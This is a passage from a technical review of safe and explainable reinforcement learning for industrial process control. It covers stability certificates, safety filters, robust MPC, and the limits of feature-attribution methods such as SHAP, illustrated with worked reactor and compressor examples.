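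The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge, and the ellipse is a certified part of it. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) certify a larger part of this region by checking the decrease in $V$ only at states where $V$ is below the chosen level, and separately checking that the next state stays in the box. The certified set can then extend to the edges of the box.

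Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested six forms of $V$ on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, with five seeds per combination. The solver certified the training box within a 15-minute limit in 59 of the 60 runs. On the pendulum, the best form gave a certified set that averaged 23% of the box. Checking further rings around the box, without retraining, made the set about six times as large. On the vehicle, a plain quadratic $V$ ended up with a certified set more than twice the size of the best neural one, so a more flexible function doesn't always give a larger set. Both systems have only two states, and the policy has 177 adjustable parameters.

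### How far verification scales

If a solver cut every dimension into ten pieces, two states would give 100 boxes, six would give a million and twelve a trillion. Real solvers split only where they need to, but the work still grows steeply. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, extended α,β-CROWN, a program that computes bounds on neural networks, and applied it to systems of increasing size. These are some of the results:

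| System | States | What Li and colleagues established | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, vehicle and two other small systems | 2 | Proof that the state reaches a small zone around the target | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that the state never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated runs converged | none |

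An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-state systems and returned no answer for the cart. For the largest drone, longer searches could still find states that violated the decrease condition. A million runs without a failure put the failure rate below about three in a million, by the same calculation as for the 50 batches, but only in the simulator.

None of Li and colleagues' nine systems is a chemical process. The cooled tank in PC-Gym, which has two physical states, would be small enough to certify, but the controller for the Industrial Benchmark, which has 180 inputs, would be too large. Size may be less of an obstacle for plants with repeated equipment. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves that units with equivalent structure can share one certificate, even when there are delays in the connections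 between them, so a solver only has to check one unit of each kind.

Model error is a separate difficulty because a solver may prove a property of equations that are slightly wrong, or of a neural network that stands in for them. In one benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), a small network approximates a drone's motion, and a successful proof applies to this approximation. Some proofs tolerate model error. For the undelayed reactor with a gain of 3, $x^2$ still falls if the real valve is up to about 27% stronger than the modelled one. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build in such tolerance by requiring the decrease to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, which may depend on the state. They tested the method on six simulated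 systems.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

A Lyapunov function guarantees that the reactor stays below 90 °C only if the whole set it certifies lies below 90 °C. Most work on safety limits in reinforcement learning instead uses "constraints", a term that covers guarantees of very different strength.

A penalty in the reward promises nothing. Even the successful one on the PC-Gym reactor did not eliminate violations.

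Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the violations out of the reward and limits their expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $c$ could be 1 for each minute above 90 °C and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the allowance. In a common method, the program multiplies the cost by a weight, which it raises while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers while it is below. Engineers then choose an allowance in minutes instead of guessing a penalty weight. But the constraint limits only the average, so a single batch can far exceed the allowance. With an allowance of one minute per batch, 99 batches that never exceed 90 °C and one that spends 100 minutes above it satisfy the constraint exactly.

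*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) criticises guarantees that hold only in expectation and argues that the lack of a way to handle safety-critical limits is a main reason industry has not adopted reinforcement learning. It requires a high probability that the process satisfies all its limits throughout a run. A separate requirement for each step would be much weaker. If every step of a 400-step batch had an independent 99.9% chance of staying within the limits, only 67% of batches would stay within them throughout.

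To reach the required probability, the method aims for a stricter limit than the real one, and the difference is called a backoff. Suppose the reactor temperature varies around its planned value with a standard deviation of 1 °C and a normal distribution. Planning for 88.4 °C would keep the risk at any one step to 5%. Planning for about 86.3 °C would keep the risk for all 400 steps together to 5%, however the steps are correlated. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) calculates a separate backoff for each limit and each time step, so a batch is slowed only where its temperature is uncertain. The specification still allows a 5% risk, so a plant running 500 batches a year could break a limit in 25 of them and still meet the specification.

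### A filter between the policy and the valve

A safety filter checks every action before it reaches the process. The most common design uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In discrete time, the filter solves

$$\min_u\ (u - u_{\text{RL}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

where $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the policy's action and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the safety margin that one step may use up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a projection, since the filter picks the permitted action closest to the requested one. If the requested action is already permitted, it passes through unchanged.

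Suppose a reactor is at 7.8 bar with a limit of 8.0, so that $h = 8.0 - p = 0.2$. The policy sets a feed $u$ between 0 and 1, the model predicts a next pressure of $p + 0.3u - 0.1$, and at least half the margin must remain after each step. (These figures are invented.) The policy requests $u = 0.9$, which would take the pressure to 7.97 bar. The rule allows at most 7.9:

$$7.8 + 0.3u - 0.1 \le 7.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \le 0.67$$

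The filter therefore cuts the feed to 0.67. If the policy keeps outputting 0.9, the pressure rises to 7.95, then 7.975, and approaches 8.0 without exceeding it.

If the true effect of the feed is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the same action takes the pressure to $7.8 + 0.45 \times 0.67 - 0.1 = 8.0$ bar, using up the whole margin in one step. At 8.0 bar the filter still permits a feed of 0.33, because its model predicts no further rise. The true pressure goes to 8.05 bar and eventually settles at about 8.07, permanently over the limit, while the filter predicts at every step that it will fall back towards 8.0. The guarantee depends on the model, and using 0.45 in the rule would restore it for any true effect up to that value. The feed at 7.8 bar would then be at most 0.44, and if the true effect were 0.3, the pressure would rise to only 7.83.

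The filter also works only if at least one available action satisfies its rule. In the example, closing the feed always lowers the pressure. If unreacted material already in the vessel raised the pressure by 0.2 bar a step even with the feed closed, no action at 7.8 bar would satisfy the rule. A valid barrier would have to account for the amount of unreacted material, and the filter would have to intervene much earlier. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main challenge as finding a barrier function whose safe region is one the available inputs can always keep the system inside. Using a barrier function is easy by comparison.

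The barrier can be learned from plant records, but the learned filter is unreliable in states the records do not cover, which are often the states where it matters most. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) applies the idea behind conservative Q-learning, training the filter to steer the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones. In the paper's experiments, this method kept the system safer than existing methods did, with little effect on task performance.

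By changing some of a policy's actions, a filter can also destabilise a process that the policy would stabilise on its own. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible results: persistent oscillation, unbounded trajectories and settling at the wrong point. The pressure that creeps up to 8.0 bar and stays there is a mild example of the last. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and filter together to avoid these failures, but only for linear systems with linear controllers, and their experiments concern obstacle avoidance.

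### Predictive control with learned parameters

Model predictive control (MPC) already accounts for limits when planning, so another approach keeps it and tunes it with reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) replaces the neural network with an MPC problem. Solving the problem gives both an action and an estimate of the long-run cost, which Q-learning compares with the cost that follows. The learning program then adjusts the problem's parameters, such as the cost terms, the assumed range of disturbances and the feedback gain used in the plan.

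The safety comes from robust MPC, which plans for the worst disturbance in a given range. A disturbance here is the gap between the predicted next state and the measured one. If the model predicts 84.0 °C and the thermometer reads 84.3 °C, the disturbance is 0.3 °C. Suppose disturbances on the heated reactor never exceed 0.5 °C a minute, and that feedback multiplies each error by −0.6. The errors can then add up to at most

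$$0.5\,(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1-0.6} = 1.25\ \text{°C}$$

so a plan that stays below 88.75 °C is safe. With no feedback, errors shrink by only 10% a minute and could add up to 5 °C, and the plan would have to stay below 85 °C. A better feedback gain therefore lets the plant run closer to its limit, and this is one of the things the program can learn.

Every update has to keep the assumed range wide enough to include all the disturbances recorded so far. To explore, the program adds a random preference to the cost function, and the optimiser still chooses an action within the tightened limits. Ordinary actor-critic training has no such safeguard.

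The guarantee assumes a linear model, with any nonlinearity treated as a disturbance, and holds only while disturbances stay within the recorded range. Zanon and Gros call the second condition a fundamental limitation because no finite set of measurements can prove that the next disturbance will not be larger. A disturbance of 0.8 °C would fall outside the range, and the guarantee would not hold until the program had widened it. Their result is also more about safety limits than stability. The standard stability proof for robust MPC assumes no discounting and a cost that measures distance from a target, and they leave the discounted case to later work.

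Zanon and Gros tested the method on a simulated evaporator with two states, concentration and pressure. The concentration had to stay between 25 and 100 and the pressure between 40 and 80. According to the undisturbed model, the cheapest steady operation has a concentration of exactly 25, where any disturbance that lowered it would break the limit, so the controller has to keep the concentration higher. Over 10,000 samples, the program reshaped the assumed disturbances and changed the feedback gain. As a result, the region where each plan must end moved closer to the cheapest operating point. They report neither the cost saved nor the number of violations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

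### Searching only among stabilising controllers

The Youla-Kučera parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s, is a formula that generates every stabilising controller for a linear plant. If the plant $P$ is itself stable, the formula is

$$K = \frac{Q}{1 - QP}$$

where $K$ is the controller and $Q$ can be any stable dynamic system. (This $Q$ has nothing to do with the critic's $Q(s,a)$, as *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021) warns.) A reinforcement learning program that adjusts only $Q$ cannot produce an unstable loop, even during training, provided the model of $P$ is right.

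The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real plant and subtracts the predicted output from the measured output. If the model is exact, this subtraction removes the effects of the controller's actions. $Q$ then receives only the setpoint and outside disturbances, so no feedback remains that could make an error grow.

On the heated reactor without delay, suppose $Q$ simply multiplies its input by a constant $q$. With an exact model, the loop is stable for any $q$, even 100, although the valve movements would be absurd. If each point of valve opening really adds 0.6 °C and the model has 0.5, the gap between the plant and the model follows

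$$e(t+1) = (0.9 - 0.1q)\,e(t)$$

and the loop is stable only for positive $q$ below 19. The guarantee has become a limit on the gain again, though a generous one.

Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing reinforcement learning control*, remove the need to write down a model. They use Willems' fundamental lemma, under which any short stretch of a linear system's operation is a weighted sum of recorded stretches, as long as the recorded inputs were varied enough. The controller finds the weights that reproduce the last few measurements, then applies them to the recorded outputs one step later to predict the next output. A neural network with built-in stability can serve as $Q$, which allows nonlinear control of the linear plant.

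They assume that the plant is linear and already stable, with one input and one output, and that engineers have an upper limit on the number of states. Predictions from a short, noisy record can be unstable even when the plant is stable. The example reactor with the more reactive feed would not qualify, because its deviations grow by 5% a minute without control.

Lawrence and colleagues compared the method with standard reinforcement learning for tuning a PI controller. Over about 100 training episodes, the standard agent often destabilised the system and struggled to recover. *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (2023), Lawrence's conference presentation of the method, reports that on a simulated pair of water tanks the loop stayed stable during and after training, with no loss in performance. Controlling the level in two tanks is easy, but the result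 matters for training on real equipment, where a single unstable episode could stop production.

For nonlinear plants, engineers usually have only a linear controller that works near one operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable nonlinear Youla dynamics* (2026) starts from such a controller and adds a learnable part that preserves its local stability. The guarantee holds only near that operating point, and a reactor starting up from cold may be far from it.

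## Why is a policy network opaque, and what do feature attributions show?

An operator may need to know why the network has just closed the steam valve, for example to decide whether to override the network or look for a faulty sensor. A proof that the heated reactor stays below 90 °C would not explain that action. Engineers have every number in the network and can calculate its output for any state, but they lack a shorter description of that calculation that a person could check.

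### What makes a network hard to read

Each neuron does a simple calculation. One common type multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A network with three inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output has 4,481 adjustable numbers, while a PID controller has three, each with a separate function. No single weight in the network represents the 90 °C limit. Many neurons together produce the response to a high temperature, and the same neurons also shape the response to concentration.

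The inputs interact, too. Suppose a controller for an air compressor consists of a single neuron:

$$u = \max(0,\ d - p)$$

Here $d$ is the forecast demand for air, $p$ is the tank pressure above its minimum and $u$ is the compressor's output, all on a scale from 0 to 1. When $d$ is larger than $p$, raising the pressure by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. When $d$ is well below $p$, the compressor is off and the same change does not affect the output. Even in this one-neuron policy, how much pressure matters depends on the values of $d$ and $p$.

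Some policies also use a recurrent network, which has a memory because it carries numbers forward from one step to the next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists recurrent networks as a common choice when the controller cannot observe the full state. Such a network could help distinguish the two batches at 80 °C that contain different amounts of unreacted feed, because their earlier readings differ. But identical current readings can then lead to different valve openings, so an explanation based only on the current readings leaves out part of the cause.

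Another part of the cause lies in training and is missing from the finished controller. A policy may close the steam valve at 78 °C because, during training, batches with that much unreacted feed overheated ten minutes later. The critic's low estimates for an open valve in that state reflected this, but engineers usually discard the critic after training. The actor still closes the valve, but its weights contain no prediction of the overheating.

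Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Feature attribution mostly explains single actions, by giving each input a score.

### How attribution methods score an input

The gradient sensitivity of input $j$ is the amount by which the action changes when that input changes very slightly:

$$g_j(s) = \left|\frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

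Researchers usually rank the inputs by averaging each one's attribution over many states. They first have to put the inputs on comparable scales, since a temperature in °C and a concentration in moles per litre have different units.

In input perturbation, engineers make a larger change to one input, keep the others fixed and run the network again. This can reveal thresholds that a gradient misses. At $d = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the compressor is off and both gradients are zero, but raising the demand $d$ to 0.5 turns it on at a level of 0.3.

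Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the action. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $C$ is any group of them that excludes $i$, and $v(C)$ is the network's output when only the inputs in $C$ are known. In effect, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when input $i$ is revealed.

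This formula is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies all of the fairness conditions that *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no inputs known. An input that never changes the output gets zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score. The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Ten inputs already produce 1,024 groups, so in practice engineers approximate the values with software such as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

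The formula does not define what it means for an input to be unknown. A network cannot run without a pressure reading, for example, so the program has to supply one. The simplest method replaces each unknown input with a fixed baseline value, which *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls Baseline Shapley. A common variant averages over many baselines.

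### One decision, two explanations

The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely. Suppose the demand is 0.5 and the pressure 0.2, so the compressor runs at 0.3. These are the outputs for two different baselines:

| Known inputs | Output with baseline $d=0$, $p=0$ | Output with baseline $d=0.5$, $p=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| Demand only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pressure only | 0 | 0.3 |
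| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the first baseline, demand adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0.3 if it is revealed second, so its score is the average, 0.4. Pressure adds nothing if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.2 if it is revealed second, so its score is −0.1. With the second baseline, demand scores 0 and pressure scores −0.2.

Both explanations are correct. The first explains why the compressor is running at 0.3 instead of standing idle, and the second why, given the demand, it is running at 0.3 instead of 0.5. An operator who sees only the second set of scores might conclude that demand has no influence, although 0.1 more demand would raise the output by 0.1.

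Attributions also depend on the method. Integrated gradients, another popular method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual state. With the first baseline, it attributes 0.5 to demand and −0.2 to pressure, whereas the Shapley values were 0.4 and −0.1. Both pairs add up to 0.3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such disagreements to choices that studies often leave unstated, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

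When inputs are correlated, the scores also depend on how the program fills in unknown values. Suppose the jacket temperature on the heated reactor always rises and falls with the reactor temperature, and the policy $u = -3x$ uses only the reactor temperature. At 2 °C above the setpoint, it closes the valve by 6 points. If the program fills in each unknown temperature independently, the reactor temperature gets the whole score of −6, but the program has run the network on combinations that never occur, such as a hot reactor with a cold jacket. If it fills in only realistic values, either temperature can be inferred from the other, so each gets −3, even though the network ignores the jacket temperature. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) points out that the SHAP package assumes independent inputs, so earlier studies that applied it to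 reinforcement learning made this assumption too, often without saying so.

A more serious problem for process control is that a score may not show how the network responds to a small change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change from the baseline and which treat separate inputs separately when the model does. It proves that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such scores may be no better than random guessing for telling whether the output rises or falls when an input rises slightly. The problem does not arise for linear models, and further assumptions about the model can avoid it.

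Suppose, for example, that a policy observes only the reactor temperature and opens the steam valve 90% at 60 °C, 38% at 79 °C, 40% at 80 °C and 42% at 81 °C. Around the 80 °C setpoint, it adds 2 points of steam for every extra degree. In the reactor equation used earlier, each error would therefore grow by a factor of $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ every minute. Yet with 60 °C as the baseline, the temperature's score at 81 °C is 42 − 90 = −48 points, which looks sensible because a hot reactor gets less steam than a cold one.

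Either a signed gradient at 80 °C or a comparison of the network's outputs at 80 °C and 81 °C would reveal the fault. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct approach, in which the user defines the exact question and then runs the model many times to answer it.

### Scores for actions and scores for performance

An input can also determine an action without affecting how well the controller performs. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent at a junction where both roads are equally short. If the agent turns left whenever it sees a certain road sign, the sign gets a large attribution score for the action, even though hiding it would not lengthen the journey.

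Applying Shapley values to the critic's estimates does not solve this. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent on a small grid should always move north, so hiding its position would change neither its actions nor its reward. The critic predicts a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. If the position is unknown, the average prediction is 8.5, and learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers it to 8. The row therefore gets a score of −0.5, although knowing it does not affect the agent's reward. To measure an input's contribution to performance, Beechey and colleagues instead calculate how much reward the agent would collect if it had to act without that input.

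In their 2025 paper they therefore separate explanations of behaviour, outcomes and predictions. A plant engineer who reads that "pressure is the most important input" needs to know which of these the importance score refers to. In most applications, including the one below, the score refers to behaviour.

### Attributions on a compressed-air system

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* applied all three methods to an industrial controller. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues modelled the compressed-air supply of a tool factory, which has three 30-kilowatt compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. They used about two weeks of plant records, taken at five-second intervals, to set up a simulator.

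The policy takes in the pressure, each compressor's current level and one to five demand forecasts spaced five seconds apart, and it sets each compressor's output. The reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for switching the on/off compressor too often. SAC still had trouble converging after some tuning. Bezold and colleagues suspect that the on/off switching and the penalties made its training too variable, and they used PPO from then on.

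Bezold and colleagues compared the trained policy with the factory's existing controller on one representative day of recorded demand. The policy kept the average pressure lower, stayed below the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. Even if all three compressors had run at full power all day, that would save about 86 kilowatt-hours. They leave a comparison over more days to later work.

They then examined the policy in three ways:

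| Method | States examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | Demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 bar | Output rises with demand at the lower pressures, smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three |
| Gradients | 800 random states | Pressure ranks first, well ahead of the next forecast |
| SHAP | 120 random states, with 1,024 others as the baseline | Pressure ranks first, usually followed by the next forecast |

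The SHAP scores also had the expected signs. Low pressure and high forecast demand raised the compressors' output, and high pressure and low forecast demand reduced it. This held in all nine combinations of low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high demand. The SHAP and gradient rankings differed only in the case with three compressors and three forecasts, where SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor above the next forecast and the gradients ranked the forecast higher.

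For comparison, Bezold and colleagues calculated SHAP scores for the same setup after only five training iterations. This time, the level of the first compressor ranked highest, ahead of pressure and demand. They conclude that attributions are informative only if the policy has learned to control the process reasonably well.

Alternatively, the early network may really have depended mostly on that compressor's level, in which case SHAP correctly described a bad controller. The change in ranking is mildly encouraging because it shows that the scores depend on what the network has learned. But if researchers accept plausible scores as evidence of a good policy and dismiss implausible ones as uninformative, no result could count against the method.

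### From plausible scores to safe operation

Bezold and colleagues argue that the attributions confirm the policy's "physical plausibility and operational safety" and support its use in safety-critical plants, though they say rare and adversarial conditions need more research first. Even under normal conditions, plausible attribution scores are weak evidence that the policy operates safely.

An attribution score can have the right sign even when the policy's response is too small. Suppose a factory is using air at 50% of its compressors' capacity, and the policy reduces their output from 90% to 70% as the pressure nears the 8 bar limit. Pressure would get a large negative score, suggesting that the policy respects the limit. But the compressors would still be supplying more air than the factory uses, so the pressure would keep rising.

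Nothing in the policy enforces the upper pressure limit either; it appears only as a penalty in the reward. The published reward formula has no penalty for low pressure, so switching off every compressor would earn the best possible score. The trained policy did not do this, so something outside the formula must have prevented it, perhaps a lower limit built into the simulator. The published reward therefore cannot explain the strong response to low pressure in the SHAP scores.

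The sweeps do not test the closed loop, because the pressure stayed fixed while demand varied, whatever the compressors did. In the factory, the pressure would respond quickly. According to the simulator's own pressure formula, a surplus of 0.02 cubic metres a second would raise it from 7.9 to 8.06 bar in one five-second step. Bezold and colleagues also calculated SHAP scores over time as demand, and then pressure, changed gradually. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but each held the other inputs fixed.

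The states used for the gradient and SHAP calculations were also artificial. Random sampling can produce combinations that are rare in a real factory, such as no demand in five seconds and full demand in ten. The researchers could instead have sampled from the plant records, which contained roughly 240,000 moments of real operation. The network also has a recurrent memory, but the description of the test states lists only pressure, forecasts and compressor levels. The same readings with a different memory might have produced different scores.

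Bezold and colleagues calculated each SHAP score for the sum of the three compressor commands, which may have hidden the role of the compressor levels. If a high level on the first compressor caused the policy to move 0.3 units of output from that machine to the second, the changes would cancel and the score would be zero. The compressor levels are the inputs most likely to affect which machine runs, so their low scores do not show that they are unimportant. Separate scores for each compressor command would show whether they matter.

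The average gradients leave out what matters most for stability. On the heated reactor without delay, the loop is stable if the policy closes the valve by less than 3.8 points for each extra degree. Three very different policies could all have an average absolute gradient of 3:

| Policy | Error factor per minute near the setpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the valve by 3 points per degree everywhere | −0.6 | Errors die out |
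| Opens the valve by 3 points per degree everywhere | 2.4 | Errors grow |
| Closes it by 21 points per degree in the 10% of states nearest the setpoint, and by 1 point elsewhere | −9.6 | The temperature swings with growing size near the setpoint |

Taking absolute values makes the first two policies look identical, and averaging makes the third look like the first. Random sampling can also easily miss a narrow region. If 800 temperatures are spread evenly between 60 °C and 100 °C, only about 20 fall within half a degree of the setpoint, where the reactor may spend most of its time. Engineers could avoid these problems by keeping each gradient separate, with its sign, and combining it with a model of the plant.

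The best evidence that the policy respects the 8-bar limit is therefore the pressure curve from the one-day simulation. The sweeps add some detail by showing directly what the network does at chosen pressures. The rankings show which inputs are worth testing further.

### Testing whether an attribution is right

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had warned about this kind of inference several years earlier in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

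Atrey and colleagues then tested some popular explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a well-known claim is that agents learn to aim for tunnels through the wall. The area around a tunnel had high scores. If the claim were right, the high scores should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved it sideways, but they weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right.

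In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency maps as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the maps hardly changed. The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them.

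Later work has tried to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common test is to remove the highest-scoring inputs and check that the agent's performance drops sharply. Removing the lowest-scoring inputs should make little difference. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six games built around similar tests, which compare the policy's outputs before and after the change. It also measures "stability", which here means that similar states get similar explanations and is unrelated to the stability of a control loop.

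Removing an input raises the same difficulty as the Shapley baseline. Xiong and colleagues often replace the input with zero. In the compressed-air study, the pressure input is scaled so that zero represents the target pressure, so setting it to zero would indicate that the pressure is exactly right. Any drop in performance would then show the effect of a false reading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that a language model's scores must predict what happens when someone changes the inputs, and that the model must have been trained on changes of that kind. A process controller could meet the second condition if its training included missing or faulty sensor readings.

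Some methods explain a copy of the policy. Xiong and colleagues' TabularSHAP trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the network, then calculates SHAP values for the trees. These values explain the network only to the extent that the trees imitate it well. *ReShap* (2026) measures the quality of the imitation by the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. This works for games with a few possible moves, but two controllers will almost never choose exactly the same valve opening. Engineers would therefore have to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and might need a stricter limit near 90 °C than at 70 °C.

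A more demanding test is to predict a policy's behaviour from an explanation of it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, study systems in which a language model uses tools such as SHAP to explain a policy in ordinary English. They train three policies with different goals in Crafter, a survival game. For each explanation, a second language model proposes five changes to the game state and uses only the explanation to predict what the policy will do after each change. A program then runs the policy and counts the correct predictions.

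The best existing method got only 20% of the predictions right. A language model with no set procedure for using the tools scored 14%, although its explanations were rated 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. Kim and colleagues' method treats a draft explanation as a set of claims, checks the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy, and removes those that fail. This raised the score to 46%. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the policy left the score at 18%, so the improvement came from the checks.

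The score is based on predictions drawn from each explanation's own claims, not on the share of its statements that are true. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may therefore produce predictions that are easier to get right. More than half of the best method's predictions were still wrong, in a game with a handful of actions, which is easier to predict than three continuous compressor commands.

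Feature attributions seem especially unreliable for the direction of an effect. In a test on features inside a language model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores correlated modestly (about 0.26) with the size of the features' effects and almost not at all with their direction.

### Stating the expected explanation in advance

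In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) tried to make attributions testable in a real factory. They argue that explanation methods often lack falsifiability, meaning that no result could prove an explanation wrong. They therefore write down hypotheses before looking at the attribution scores.

The factory belongs to a German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of part, which wait in a limited buffer until one of four assembly stations needs them. The agent decides which type to make next, in lots of 50. Its reward penalises shortages in the buffer and, as a secondary goal, changeovers between types. Fischer and colleagues derived two hypotheses from this reward. The first is that high demand for a part or low stock of it should count in favour of making it. The second is that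 having just made the part should also count in favour, because making it again needs no changeover.

They tested these hypotheses on 103 decisions with two methods. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_i}$$

Both methods supported both hypotheses for the part that the agent made most often. For example, Input × Gradient gave its strongest score, −0.17, to a large stock of that part, which counted against making more of it. The results were less clear for parts that the agent rarely made. Overall, DeepSHAP matched the hypotheses more often, and it did so again for a different production week, in which Input × Gradient gave contradictory results.

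Because Input × Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, an input of zero always gets a score of zero, however sensitive the network is to it. The agent has an input that is 1 if it has just made part 7 and 0 otherwise, so the method can never show that *not* having just made part 7 influenced a decision, which DeepSHAP did show. The same weakness would affect a reactor controller whose temperature input is zero at the setpoint.

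The hypotheses were not very strict, because the two goals can conflict. Low stock of a part is a reason to switch to it, but the cost of a changeover is a reason not to. When a score had an unexpected sign, Fischer and colleagues could often explain it by the other goal. For instance, high long-term demand for part 1 counted in favour of making part 8. They call this unintuitive but suggest that part 8 was more urgent at the time. They acknowledge that they had no precise rule for deciding when a score contradicts a hypothesis.

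A match with experts' expectations also does not show that the scores agree with the network. Fischer and colleagues did not measure fidelity, and they had to rebuild the network because the explanation software could not read the original. The rebuilt version chose a different action from the original in five cases.

Their idea would be stronger if each hypothesis included a prediction of what the network will do. On the factory line, engineers could predict that the agent will switch to part 8 if that part's stock drops to zero while everything else stays the same. They could make this change in every recorded state, run the original network and count how often the prediction fails. On the compressed-air system, they could predict that at 7.9 bar the policy will turn off the on/off compressor when forecast demand falls from 60% to 20%. They would still have to run the policy and the simulator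 together to find out whether this keeps the pressure below 8 bar. Fischer and colleagues have not tried their procedure outside scheduling, but they name the chemical industry as a possible next step.

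## Do explanations of consequences and alternatives help operators?

When the steam valve closes at 78 °C, well below the limit, an operator is more likely to ask what closing it is expected to achieve, or why the controller did not leave it open, than which sensor reading had the highest attribution score. The first two questions are about the future, so the answers have to come from a critic or a simulator.

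### Splitting the expected reward

Suppose the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ is 34 for closing the valve to 20% and 25 for leaving it at 50%. These figures show which action is better but not why. Reward decomposition breaks them into parts. The reward is already a sum of product, steam and the penalty above 90 °C, so $Q$ can be split by objective and by time:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_{t,k}\Big]$$

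where $r_{t,k}$ is what objective $k$ contributes at step $t$. The controller takes action $a$ first and follows its policy after that. With invented figures for the heated reactor, the result might look like this:

| | Product | Steam | Penalty above 90 °C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 20%: first ten minutes | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
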